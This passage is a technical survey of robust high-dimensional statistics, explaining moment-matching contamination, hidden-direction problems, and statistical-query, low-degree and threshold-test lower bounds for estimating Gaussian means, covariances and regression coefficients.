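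A must also be a lightly corrupted version of a shifted Gaussian. For total-variation contamination, Diakonikolas and colleagues start with the shifted Gaussian and add a polynomial of degree m to its density on an interval around the centre. The polynomial's m + 1 coefficients are enough to satisfy m + 1 linear equations, which keep the total probability at 1 and make each of the m moments equal the unshifted Gaussian's. The adversary deletes clean points where the polynomial is negative and adds poisoned points where it is positive. Most of the proof shows that the polynomial is small, so these changes affect much less of the data than the size of the shift would suggest.

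An additive adversary can also match many moments. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) fill the gap between the shifted Gaussian and the standard one with contamination, then adjust that contamination with a polynomial. With 5% contamination, their construction matches m moments while hiding a shift of order 1/√m.

At a fixed ε, the adversary cannot match ever more moments and still hide a large shift. For small enough ε, the 2017 construction corrupts an ε fraction of the distribution and hides a shift of 100ε, but the number of matched moments grows only as the fourth root of log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 1% to one in a million multiplies that number by only about 1.3. The same paper proves that if about √log(1/ε) moments match, the shift can be at most a constant times ε.

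*Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017), which analyses an early spectral algorithm for the problem, calls it extremely unlikely for a general non-Gaussian distribution to agree with the Gaussian beyond the third moment. This suggests that accidental contamination will rarely match more moments than that, but an adversary can deliberately choose a distribution that does.

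### Why random projections miss the direction

Suppose the analyst projects the data onto a direction u whose overlap with v, the inner product u·v, is t. Each projected value is

t × (a draw from A) + √(1−t²) × (an independent standard Gaussian draw).

When t is small, the draw from A contributes little compared with the Gaussian noise. In the example with three matched moments, the fourth moment exceeds the Gaussian's value of 3 by 2.7 along v, but by only 2.7t⁴ along u. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√1,000 with v, so the fourth moment along it is about 3.0000027.

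Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2017 paper, using the chi-squared distance, which is the average squared relative difference between two densities. Along a single line, the number of samples needed to detect a difference is roughly one divided by this distance. Projecting onto u multiplies the distance from A to the Gaussian by at most t^(2(m+1)). In the example, the distance is about 0.44 along v and at most about 4 × 10⁻¹³ along a typical random direction u. A few dozen samples would be enough to detect the difference along v, but detecting it along u would take more than 10¹².

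This is because each additional matched moment removes the part of the difference between A and the Gaussian that projection would shrink least. The difference is a sum of terms, one for each Hermite polynomial (a standard family of polynomials suited to the Gaussian), and projection multiplies the term of degree i by tⁱ. If the first m moments match, the terms of degree 1 to m are zero, and projection multiplies the rest by t^(m+1) or a higher power of t.

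Trying many random directions doesn't help either. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10⁶⁰ has an overlap with v of even 1/2.

### Why exhaustive search needs only about d samples

The brute-force search described earlier for estimating the mean can also find v, by picking the direction on its list along which the data look least Gaussian.

This works with surprisingly few samples. For a given direction, the probability that truly Gaussian data look badly wrong by chance falls exponentially with the number of samples n. The list is exponentially long in d, so if n is a large enough multiple of d, a false alarm is unlikely anywhere on the list.

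No method can use many fewer samples. In their work on confidence sets, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if A has mean 0, any test needs at least about d/(8χ²) samples, where χ² is the chi-squared distance between A and the Gaussian. For the example with three matched moments and d = 1,000, this is about 280 samples. With fewer than that, any test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 19%.

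The chi-squared distance matters because the adversary can make it tiny by choosing a small shift. If ε is 0.1 and the shift is 0.03, additive poison can fill the gap between the shifted and standard Gaussians almost exactly at every value below 3.5. The mixture then differs noticeably from the standard Gaussian only in the upper tail, which contains about one point in 5,000. Such a shift is hard for any algorithm to detect, however long it runs. If an analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, a reliable confidence region for the mean must therefore have a width of at least order 1/√log(n/d), even when the data are clean, because the data might be poisoned in this way.

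### What the spectral method needs

A simple way to find v is to estimate all the moments of order m + 1, including averages of products of different coordinates. These moments form a table of d^(m+1) numbers called a moment tensor. According to *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), this method takes roughly d^(m+1) samples and a similar amount of time.

A spectral method needs only about the square root of that number, because it can find v without estimating each entry accurately. Dudeja and Hsu (2022), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Tensor PCA and Related Problems via Communication Complexity*, analyse a version for odd m. For m = 3, it works as follows:

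1. For each data point x, compute ‖x‖² − d, the amount by which its squared length exceeds the Gaussian average.
2. Multiply the matrix xxᵀ by this number, and average the result over all the data.
3. Subtract 2 from each diagonal entry, which is what a standard Gaussian would contribute.
4. Return the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.

With unlimited data, the matrix in step 3 would be exactly (fourth moment of A − 3) × vvᵀ, so its only nonzero eigenvalue would have eigenvector v. In the example with three matched moments, that eigenvalue is 2.7. The weighting reveals v because an unusually large component along v makes both ‖x‖² and (v·x)² large.

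With n samples, the matrix also contains random noise. For each point, ‖x‖² − d is typically of order √d, and xxᵀ has an eigenvalue of about d. After averaging, the largest eigenvalue of the noise is of order d/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. At d = 1,000 and n = 10,000 this is of order 10, which is enough to hide the 2.7. It falls to order 1 only when n reaches about d², or a million. The calculation then takes only about 10¹² multiplications.

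For general m, the requirement is about d^((m+1)/2) samples. When m = 1, the variance differs along v, and the method reduces to finding the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, as the spectral filter does. The table gives approximate sample sizes for d = 1,000. They omit constants and logarithmic factors, and apply when A's (m+1)th moment differs substantially from the Gaussian's.

| Matched moments m | Search over all directions | Spectral method | Estimating every moment of order m + 1 |
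|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 10⁹ |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The m = 3 row accounts for the gap between d and d² samples in robust covariance estimation. With 100,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, an exhaustive search would find the hidden direction, but the spectral method would not. Dudeja and Hsu describe the whole range between d and d^((m+1)/2) samples as conjecturally hard, provided A has a smooth enough density. If A takes only a few exact values, lattice algorithms can find v quickly from about d samples, no matter how many moments match.

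## Statistical-query lower bounds

When m moments match, the spectral method needs about d^((m+1)/2) samples to find the hidden direction, while exhaustive search needs only about d. A better fast algorithm might close this gap, and ruling that out requires a theorem that covers many algorithms at once. The first such theorems for these problems concern statistical query (SQ) algorithms, a class that Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s.

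### An oracle in place of the data

An SQ algorithm gets information about the data distribution only by querying an oracle, without access to individual data points. Each query is a function f that gives every possible data point a value between −1 and 1. The oracle returns the average of f over the distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. The algorithm can use the answer to choose its next query.

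Anyone who has samples can simulate the oracle. The average of f over n random samples typically misses the true average by about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² samples, and a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million. SQ lower bounds show that an SQ algorithm must either ask an enormous number of queries, which would take too long, or ask at least one query with a tiny tolerance, which would take too many samples to simulate.

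For rare events, 1/√n overstates the sampling error. If one point in 10,000 is an outlier, a million samples give that proportion to within about 0.00001. A finer version of the oracle, VSTAT(t), therefore gives each function the error it would have with t samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their bounds for both versions in their 2017 paper on robust estimation.

Most standard methods, including gradient descent and methods based on moments, can be implemented in the statistical-query model. To run the spectral filter, for example, an algorithm queries the average of each product of two coordinates (suitably truncated and rescaled), which takes about 500,000 queries when d = 1,000. It computes the top eigenvector without further queries, then queries the fraction of the data beyond each candidate cut-off in that direction. To remove points, it multiplies every later query by a function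 that is 0 on the removed region.

Exhaustive search can also be written as an SQ algorithm, with at least one query per direction. A single dataset of about log(Q)/τ² samples is enough to answer a fixed list of Q queries to within τ, so about d/τ² samples are enough for 2^O(d) directions. SQ lower bounds therefore show that an algorithm with so few samples must make a huge number of queries, not that the data lack the information.

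The statistical-query model leaves out methods that depend on the exact values of individual points, such as the lattice algorithms mentioned earlier. It also allows the oracle to give the most misleading answer within the tolerance, whereas real sampling errors are random.

### Why each query rules out few directions

Let G be the standard Gaussian and P_v the hidden-direction distribution with direction v. Suppose the true distribution is P_v for some v on a long list. The oracle can answer a query f with the average of f under G whenever this is within τ of the average under P_v. This answer rules out only the directions for which the two averages differ by more than τ. If every query rules out few directions, the algorithm needs many queries.

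The proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues relies on the correlation between two hidden-direction distributions P_v and P_w, which is the average under G of

(P_v/G − 1)(P_w/G − 1).

If v = w, this is χ², the chi-squared distance between A and the Gaussian. Otherwise it is at most |v·w|^(m+1) χ², for the same reason as for random projections.

A high-dimensional space contains a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. For any constant c between 0 and 1/2, d-dimensional space has 2^Ω(d^c) directions whose pairwise overlaps are at most of order d^(c−1/2), where Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. Picking directions at random can produce such a list.

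Now suppose that a query f exposes N directions on a list whose overlaps are at most t.

- For each exposed direction, the averages of f under P_v and G differ by more than τ. The N differences therefore add up to more than Nτ in absolute value.
- This total is also the average under G of f multiplied by a sum of N terms of the form ±(P_v/G − 1), with the signs chosen to make every contribution positive.
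- Since f is at most 1 in absolute value, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total by the square root of the sum of all N² correlations, ignoring their signs.
- N of these correlations equal χ², and the others are at most t^(m+1)χ². So N²τ² is at most Nχ² + N²t^(m+1)χ².

So N is at most χ²/(τ² − t^(m+1)χ²), provided the denominator is positive. If τ² = 2t^(m+1)χ², each query exposes at most 1/t^(m+1) directions.

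For example, a million-dimensional space contains more than 10⁴⁴ directions with pairwise overlaps of at most 0.02. In the earlier example with three matched moments, χ² is about 0.44, so the correlations are at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸. A query with a tolerance of 0.0004, which corresponds to about seven million samples, can detect at most about six million directions. An algorithm limited to such queries would therefore need more than 10³⁷ queries.

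The SQ dimension of a problem is, roughly, the number of nearly uncorrelated distributions among its possible answers. If it is large, an SQ algorithm needs many queries or a very small tolerance. For the hidden-direction problem, an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a query with a tolerance of about d^(−(m+1)/4). That tolerance corresponds to about d^((m+1)/2) samples, the same as for the spectral method, so no fast SQ algorithm needs far fewer samples than the spectral method does.

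The bound also applies to some problems with clean data. A mixture of k thin, parallel Gaussians can match the first 2k − 1 moments of a standard Gaussian, so an SQ algorithm needs d^Ω(k) time to learn the mixture, although about k log d samples contain enough information to learn it.

The 2017 proof gives a weak bound when χ² is large and none when it is infinite. In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the correlation argument with a direct analysis of how much the average of any bounded function can change when v is random. Their bound requires only that the moments match approximately. They also describe a case that a single query of tolerance d^(−(m+2)/4) can solve, so the 1/4 in the exponent cannot be improved in general.

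This improvement matters when most of the data are corrupt. If only a fraction α is clean, an algorithm can at best return a short list of candidate means, one of which should be close to the truth. An adversary that matches m moments can hide the true mean at a distance of order α^(−1/m) from every candidate. The new bound removes a factor of about e^(α^(−2/m)) that made the older bound for this problem useless once α fell well below (log d)^(−m/2).

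### Limits on estimating a Gaussian

In Gaussian mean estimation under total-variation contamination, an adversary who matches m moments can hide a shift of order ε√log(1/ε)/m². Diakonikolas and colleagues deduce that an SQ algorithm with error smaller than this shift needs either 2^Ω(d^(1/12)) queries or a query with tolerance of about d^(−m/6), which corresponds to d^(m/3) samples.

An algorithm that reduces the filter's error by a factor of K must cope with an adversary who matches about √K moments, so it needs d^Ω(√K) samples. Reaching an error of order ε requires K to be about √log(1/ε), which takes d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) samples. In this sense, the filter's error is the best possible for a polynomial-time SQ algorithm.

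For a fixed ε, however, d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) is a fixed power of d. The bound exceeds every polynomial in d only as ε shrinks, and the factor √log(1/ε) is only about 3.7 even at ε = 10⁻⁶.

A similar bound holds for estimating the covariance in spectral norm when the clean variance is known to lie between 1/2 and 2 in every direction. An SQ algorithm with error below order ε log(1/ε)/m⁴ needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−m/6). Error of order ε again requires d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) samples. The fast algorithm described earlier achieves error of order ε log(1/ε) in the stricter Frobenius norm, so polynomial-time SQ algorithms can't improve on its rate in either norm.

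For the mean, the higher-moment filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches an error of order ε in time d^O(√log(1/ε)), ignoring factors that depend only on ε. It works as follows:

1. Run the ordinary filter, which gives an estimate with an error of order ε√log(1/ε), and shift the data so that this estimate lies at the origin.
2. Estimate all moments up to order √log(1/ε), including the averages of products of different coordinates.
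3. If these differ substantially from a standard Gaussian's, construct a polynomial whose average over the data is much too far from its Gaussian average. Corrupted points must be responsible, so remove the points where the polynomial takes extreme values, and return to step 2.
4. Once the moments nearly match, they can still differ noticeably only within a small set of directions. Search that low-dimensional subspace by brute force, and take the mean to be zero in all other directions.

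The last step is safe because an adversary who matches about √log(1/ε) moments can hide a shift of at most order ε. The exponent of d grows as ε shrinks in both results, but it contains log^(1/4)(1/ε) in the lower bound and log^(1/2)(1/ε) for the algorithm, so the exact exponent is still unknown.

### Why the adversary must be able to delete points

Neither of these bounds holds for an additive adversary. For the mean, the polynomial-time filter described earlier reaches an error of order ε. For the covariance, concurrent work cited by Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) also reaches order ε, in time poly(d) · 2^polylog(1/ε), where polylog(1/ε) is a power of log(1/ε). The best possible error is of order ε under both kinds of contamination, so the adversary's ability to delete points makes the problem harder only for algorithms with limited running time.

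For the mean, the shift an adversary can hide depends on how much variance it can remove from the clean data. Outliers that shift the average by s add at least s²/ε to the variance, and the adversary must offset this increase to stay hidden. An additive adversary replaces an ε share of the distribution with outliers, which reduces the clean part's contribution to the variance from 1 to 1 − ε. So s²/ε can be at most about ε, and the hidden shift is at most of order ε. An adversary who can also delete the most extreme ε share of the points removes about ε log(1/ε) of variance, which allows a shift of order ε√log(1/ε).

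A similar calculation with the fourth moment covers the covariance. Suppose the clean variance along v is 1 − a and an additive adversary matches four moments. Ignoring smaller terms, the poison must contribute ε + a to the second moment and 3ε + 6a to the fourth. The average fourth power of any variable is at least the square of its average second power, so

(ε + a)² ≤ ε(3ε + 6a).

This limits a to about 4.4ε. Deleting the tails instead lowers the fourth moment by about ε log²(1/ε), which allows a variance error of order ε log(1/ε).

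### Sample gaps that need only added points

The adversary can hide a much larger error in the covariance if only the first three moments have to match. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the two-Gaussian poison from the previous section, now centred at ±√(4/(5ε)) along v. At ε = 10%, these centres are at about ±2.8, and the clean variance along v is only 0.11, a ninth of the variance of the contaminated data in that direction.

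Estimating every clean variance to within a factor of 2 requires detecting this. For any small constant c, an SQ algorithm that does so needs either 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries or about d^(2−5c) samples. The sample bound nearly matches the d² samples that known fast algorithms use.

The proof requires a corruption rate ε of at least order 1/log d. At lower rates the adversary has to place the poisoned points further out, and χ² grows roughly as e^(4/(5ε)), from about 16 at ε = 10% to about 11,000 at ε = 5%. Since the sample bound is roughly d²/χ², the proof gives no useful bound at ε = 5% in 1,000 dimensions, though it does in much higher dimensions.

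For a k-sparse mean, which has only k nonzero coordinates, the adversary needs to match only the first moment. They can do this by drawing all the poisoned points from one Gaussian on the opposite side of the origin from the clean data. In general, matching one moment produces no gap, because typical directions have an overlap of 1/√d, and the resulting bound of about d samples is no more than exhaustive search needs. Sparse directions overlap much less. If two vectors each have k coordinates equal to 1/√k and the rest equal to 0, their overlap is the number of nonzero positions they share, divided by k. With k = 100 and d = 100,000, two such vectors chosen at random share 0.1 positions on average, so their overlap is usually 0 and otherwise rarely more than 0.01.

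With one matched moment, the correlation scales as the square of the overlap, which is about 1/k². An SQ algorithm that estimates a mean of length 1 to within 1/2 therefore needs either about k² samples or superpolynomially many queries. More precisely, if d is at least 8k² and the corruption rate is k^(−c/4), it needs either d^Ω(ck^c) queries or about k^(2−3c) samples, for any constant c between 0 and 1. In the example, k² is 10,000 and k log d is about 1,150.

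The table summarises the four results. The last column gives the approximate number of samples an SQ algorithm needs if it makes only polynomially many queries.

| Task | Adversary | Samples for exhaustive search | Samples for SQ algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, error of order ε | Adds and deletes | d/ε² | d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) |
| Gaussian covariance in spectral norm, error of order ε | Adds and deletes | d/ε² | d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)) |
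| Gaussian covariance in spectral norm, within a factor of 2 | Adds only | d | d² |
| k-sparse Gaussian mean, constant error | Adds only | k log d | k² |

### Regression when the inputs are clean

An additive adversary, who can only add corruption, can still cause a gap larger than any polynomial if the analyst can trust part of each data point. Linear regression estimates coefficients β from data points that each have an input vector x and a response y = x·β + noise. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the adversary can corrupt both inputs and responses, the best possible error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε), and fast algorithms nearly achieve it.

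Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, consider an adversary who leaves the inputs alone. Each response has the same probability ε of being corrupt, but a corrupt response can depend on x. The best possible error is then of order

σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With enough data, this error tends to zero even if ε stays fixed.

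The improvement comes from data points with large inputs. An error of r in a coefficient changes the prediction by r|x|, so the same disturbance in y corresponds to a smaller error in β when |x| is large. With one input variable, the analyst can discard all points with |x| below a threshold and fit a line to the rest by minimising the average absolute error (median regression). This fails with many input variables because nearly all input vectors have length about √d. The analyst must instead select points with large projections separately for each direction, and the only known way is an exhaustive search.

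Even with unlimited computing power, the gain grows slowly with the number of samples. At ε = 10%, the factor √log(nε²/d + e) is about 1.6 with 1,000 samples per coefficient and 3.0 with a million.

Median regression on all the data achieves an error of σε, and a linear program can compute it quickly. To reach a smaller error σδ, where δ < ε, SQ algorithms need either exponentially many queries or a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(ε²/δ²)). Reducing the error from σε to σε/3 therefore multiplies the ε²/δ² term in the exponent by nine, whereas the number of samples that exhaustive search needs grows only linearly with d.

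The proof again uses a hidden direction, β. Among data points with the same response y, the inputs are standard Gaussian except along β. The adversary chooses the corrupt responses so that, for every y, about ε²/δ² moments along β match the Gaussian's. The overall distribution of the inputs remains exactly Gaussian.

This adversary is weaker than one who can also corrupt the inputs, yet the gap is larger. Clean inputs reduce the lowest error achievable with unlimited computation, but polynomial-time SQ algorithms can't exploit them. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found a mistake in an earlier proof that clean inputs bring no improvement. The corruption in that proof changed the distribution of the inputs. But the improvement requires the corruption rate to be the same for all inputs. If the adversary can corrupt large inputs more often and small ones less often, the best possible error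 returns to order σ(√(d/n) + ε).

An oblivious adversary is weaker still, because the corruption cannot depend on the inputs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study responses of the form y = x·β + z, where z is independent of x and equals 0 with probability α. The clean fraction α can be far below one half. About d/α samples are enough to recover β exactly, but the best known fast algorithms need about d/α². When 1% of the responses are clean, these algorithms need about a hundred times as many samples.

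In their hard case, z takes evenly spaced values with probabilities that follow a bell curve. If the spacing is of order α, z equals 0 with probability of order α, as the model requires. But an SQ algorithm can hardly distinguish this noise from Gaussian noise, and with Gaussian noise no algorithm can detect a β of length about α from far fewer than √d/α² samples. They prove that an SQ algorithm needs either more than polynomially many queries or about √d/α² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

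This bound confirms the dependence on 1/α² for SQ algorithms but not the dependence on d. It exceeds d/α, the number of samples that is enough in principle, only when α is below about 1/√d, or 1% when d = 10,000. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the true requirement is d/α², but proving it would take a different hard case because fast algorithms can solve this one with about √d/α² samples. The evenly spaced noise also has the kind of exact structure that lattice algorithms exploit, so the bound is weaker evidence about algorithms outside the SQ class.

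### Computation between queries

The SQ model counts only queries and their tolerances, so its lower bounds hold even for algorithms that do unlimited computation between queries. This makes the bounds stronger, but it also means that the model cannot be used to show a gap when the hard part is processing the answers.

Estimating the mean of a distribution with bounded fourth moments is such a case. The best possible error is of order ε^(3/4), and the known fast algorithms achieve √ε. After truncating very distant points, an SQ algorithm could query the average of every product of four coordinates, which takes about d⁴/24 queries. The answers determine the fourth moment in every direction. The algorithm could then find the direction with the largest fourth moment by exhaustive search, which takes exponential time but no queries, and use a few more queries to remove outliers in that direction.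 Repeating this until no direction has a large fourth moment gives an error of order ε^(3/4), using polynomially many queries with tolerances at least inverse polynomial in d. SQ lower bounds therefore cannot show a superpolynomial gap for this task, and the evidence that it is hard comes from reductions.

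## Lower bounds against polynomial tests

Low-degree tests evaluate a single polynomial on the whole dataset, so they have access to individual data points, which statistical query algorithms do not. The polynomial's degree limits these tests and serves as a proxy for running time. For the hidden-direction problem, lower bounds against the two classes give almost the same sample sizes.

### The advantage of a polynomial

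A low-degree test evaluates a polynomial p at the coordinates of all n data points and compares the result with a threshold. For example, the sum of ‖x‖² over the data is a polynomial of degree 2. Wein gives the example of the number of triangles in a graph, which is a polynomial of degree 3 if each pair of vertices has a variable equal to 1 when an edge joins them and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the data come either from a standard Gaussian or from a hidden-direction distribution with a random direction v. In *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) define the advantage of a polynomial p as the difference between its averages under the two sources, divided by the larger of its two standard deviations. If the advantage is γ, a threshold halfway between the averages is at least γ/2 standard deviations from each. By Chebyshev's inequality,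 the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at most 8/γ², which is 8% for an advantage of 10.

Lower bounds usually divide only by the standard deviation on Gaussian data. This can only increase the advantage, so a small value still rules out a large one under the full definition. It also makes the best polynomial easy to find. If each term of p may involve at most ℓ data points, the largest possible squared advantage is at most the sum, for j from 1 to ℓ, of

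(number of ways to choose j of the n points) × (average of c(v, w)^j).

Here v and w are independent random directions, and c(v, w) is the correlation between P_v and P_w from the previous section.

In the example with three matched moments, if d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the sum for ℓ = 20 is about 0.01, so no polynomial whose terms each involve at most 20 data points has an advantage much above 0.1. With a million samples, the sum reaches about 53 at ℓ = 3, which corresponds to an advantage of about 7.

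c(v, w) is typically of order d^(−(m+1)/2), so the first few terms are small when n is well below d^((m+1)/2). For very large j, rare pairs of directions that nearly coincide dominate the average, and the terms can grow again. Exhaustive search uses these later terms. As long as ℓ is below a small power of d, the advantage stays below 1 for n up to about d^((m+1)/2)/χ².

### Why degree stands in for running time

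A polynomial of degree k in the nd coordinates of the data has up to about (nd)^k terms. Evaluating them one by one therefore takes polynomial time when k is fixed, and time exponential in a power of d when k = d^0.1.

The correspondence between degree and running time is only approximate because some polynomials can be computed much faster than their degree suggests. Suppose a covariance matrix in 1,000 dimensions has one eigenvalue of 1.5 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The sum of their 20th powers is about 4,300, compared with 1,000 if all the eigenvalues were 1. This sum is a polynomial of degree 20 in the matrix entries, and repeated matrix multiplication computes it quickly. Detecting a large eigenvalue in this way generally takes a degree of about log d, where d is the dimension. Researchers therefore want a lower bound to cover degrees somewhat above log d before they treat it as evidence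 against polynomial-time algorithms. The bound for the hidden-direction problem covers much higher degrees, up to a power of d.

### The link with statistical queries

The sample size d^((m+1)/2) also appeared in the SQ lower bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a general explanation for this match from *Statistical query algorithms and low-degree tests are almost equivalent* (Brennan, Bresler, Hopkins, Li and Schramm, 2021).

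Both bounds depend on how often c(v, w) is large. An SQ bound follows if the average correlation is small over every sufficiently large collection of pairs of directions. A low-degree bound follows if the average of c(v, w)^j is small for every j up to ℓ. Each condition limits how common highly correlated pairs can be, so each implies a version of the other.

The equivalence has conditions:

- The data must be independent draws from one distribution, and the task must be to tell that distribution from a known one. A random graph is a single object, so the equivalence does not apply directly to planted clique, although polynomial tests do.
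- The correlations must be finite.
- A statistical query can apply any bounded function to a data point, including a sharp cut-off that no low-degree polynomial reproduces. To get an SQ bound from a bound on polynomials of low degree in each point, one must also show that the finer details of the distribution matter little.

Where these conditions hold, the two lower bounds are close to being one piece of evidence.

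### Thresholds without a large advantage

Thresholding a polynomial can distinguish two sources even if the polynomial's advantage is tiny. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which two sources each produce a standard Gaussian value with probability 1%. Otherwise, the first produces 0 and the second produces 0.00001. Checking whether a single sample exceeds 0.000005 identifies the source more than 99% of the time. But the averages differ by only about 0.00001 and the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the polynomial p(x) = x has an advantage of about 0.0001. No polynomial of degree up to 10 has an advantage above 0.01 on one sample.

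The rare Gaussian values make the variance large but hardly affect the threshold test. A bound on the advantage therefore rules out only tests whose success one could prove from the mean and variance. A polynomial threshold test may compare any low-degree polynomial with any threshold, however the polynomial's values are distributed. In his 2025 survey, Wein described ruling out such tests as an open problem that seemed beyond current techniques.

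In November 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that low-degree polynomial threshold tests fail on the hidden-direction problem when there are too few samples. Suppose that m is even, that the number of samples n is below d^((1/4−c)m) for some constant c > 0, and that m and the polynomial's degree are both below a small power of d. Then the probability that any threshold test gives a positive answer differs by at most 0.11 between the two sources, so its false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.89. A test that does better with so few samples needs a polynomial whose degree is at least a small power of d.

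The proof adapts methods from work on pseudorandom generators, whose designers also have to show that certain tests cannot tell two distributions apart:

1. Start with n Gaussian points and replace them one at a time with points from the hidden-direction distribution. If each replacement changes the probability of a positive answer by much less than 1/n, all n replacements together change it only slightly.
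2. Replace the sharp threshold with a smooth function that differs from it only where p is small compared with its own derivatives along v. Gaussian data rarely fall there.
3. Expand the smooth function as a Taylor series in the new point's component along v. The terms up to degree m have the same average under both sources, because the first m moments match.
4. For the smooth function, the derivative of order t along a random direction is only of order d^(−t/4). What remains after step 3 is therefore at most about d^(−m/4) per replacement, or n·d^(−m/4) in total.

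The exponent is 1/4 instead of 1/2 because of polynomials such as ‖x‖². The second derivative of ‖x‖² is 2 in every direction, and the square root of the sum of squares of all its second derivatives is 2√d. The second derivative in any one direction is therefore a fraction 1/√d, or d^(−2/4), of this total. For a polynomial without such regular structure, the fraction would typically be about 1/d.

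### A test that needs only d^(m/4) samples

The same polynomial ‖x‖² shows that no stronger bound holds for every choice of A. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct an A that takes one extreme value R, slightly larger than d^(1/4), with probability about R^(−m). They adjust its density near the centre so that m moments still match.

For d = 10,000, the squared length of a Gaussian point averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141. A point with a component of 30 along v has a squared length of about 10,900, more than six standard deviations above the average. The test therefore only has to check whether any point is unusually long. About d^(m/4) samples are enough for such a point to appear, ignoring logarithmic factors.

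The sum of (‖x‖² − d)^(2t) over all data points, with t about log n, expresses this search as a polynomial. The high power makes the largest value dominate the sum. The degree is about 4 log n, far below a power of d.

Under the older bounds, a fast test seemed to need about d^(m/2) samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that threshold tests are slightly more powerful than SQ algorithms and low-degree tests on some hidden-direction problems. However, the older low-degree bound divides by χ², which is infinite when A takes one exact value with positive probability, so it gives no useful bound for this example. The SQ figure of d^(m/2) comes from the standard conversion of tolerance into samples, which overstates how many samples a query needs when it concerns rare events, such as points with very large norm.

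This example would be ineffective as contamination, since a filter could remove the points with the largest norm. An adversary who avoids such extreme values might be able to force threshold tests to use d^(m/2) samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether the bound improves in this way when χ² is bounded.

The weaker exponent also limits what the theorem implies for robust estimation. Exhaustive search needs about d samples, so the bound of d^(m/4) shows a gap only when m is greater than 4. The gap between d and d² samples for estimating a Gaussian's covariance relies on matching three moments, so the new theorem does not confirm it against all threshold tests. The theorem does give a gap for distributions with more bounded moments. With eight bounded moments, low-degree threshold tests need nearly d² samples to reach an error of order ε^(7/8). Planted clique has no comparable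 result yet.

### Gaussian means with missing data

An adversary can create a large gap without adding or altering any data points. Two papers from March 2026 study this case: *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues) and *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas). The clean data are Gaussian with known variance 1 and unknown mean. The adversary chooses the probability that each data point goes missing. This probability can depend on the point's value but cannot exceed ε. In a medical trial, for example, patients who tolerate a drug badly may drop out more often. The analyst knows how many points are missing but not their values.

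If the adversary can only hide points, the error tends to zero with enough data even when ε stays fixed, whereas an adversary who can add points keeps it at order ε or more. Suppose two Gaussians have means 0 and ρ along some direction, so that the ratio of their densities at x is e^(ρx − ρ²/2). Hiding points can lower a density by a factor of at most 1 − ε, which masks the difference only up to about x = log(1/(1−ε))/ρ. For ε = 10% and ρ = 0.02, that is about 5.3, and fewer than one Gaussian point in ten million lies beyond it. The analyst needs enough data to see points that far out, so the required sample size grows exponentially in 1/ρ².

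Known fast algorithms use high moments to detect changes in the tails. Hiding points changes an even moment by a factor of at most 1/(1−ε) in either direction, while shifting the mean by ρ multiplies the moment of order 2k by at least 1 + kρ². For ε = 10%, the shift becomes detectable once kρ² exceeds about 0.235. With ρ = 0.1, this means using the 48th moment. In d dimensions, Verchand and colleagues use a sum-of-squares program to bound the moment in every direction at once, which takes d^O(k) samples.

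The table gives their sample sizes for a small constant ε and error ρ. It omits constants in the exponents, factors in the last column that depend only on ρ, and logarithmic factors in the exponent of the last entry.

| Task with missing data | Any algorithm | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean | d·e^(1/ρ²) | d^(1/ρ²) |
| Gaussian covariance, relative spectral norm | d·e^(1/ρ) | d^(1/ρ) |
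| Linear regression | d·e^(1/ρ²) | d·e^(1/ρ²) |

For fast algorithms that estimate the mean, halving the error multiplies the exponent of d in the sample size by about four, for example from d² to about d⁸. With unlimited computing power, the sample size stays proportional to d. Verchand and colleagues prove that this statistical requirement must multiply d by the exponential factor, so the smaller requirement that Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas quote from earlier work, which adds the two, is too low.

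The evidence that fast algorithms need so many samples again comes from a hidden-direction problem. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas let the adversary use half of the allowed contamination ε to make the observed data exactly standard Gaussian within about ε/ρ of the centre. The remaining difference is in the tails, and a small polynomial adjustment near the centre cancels its effect on the low moments. The number of moments that match the Gaussian's is then about ε²/ρ², up to a logarithmic factor. This implies lower bounds for SQ algorithms, low-degree tests and polynomial threshold tests.

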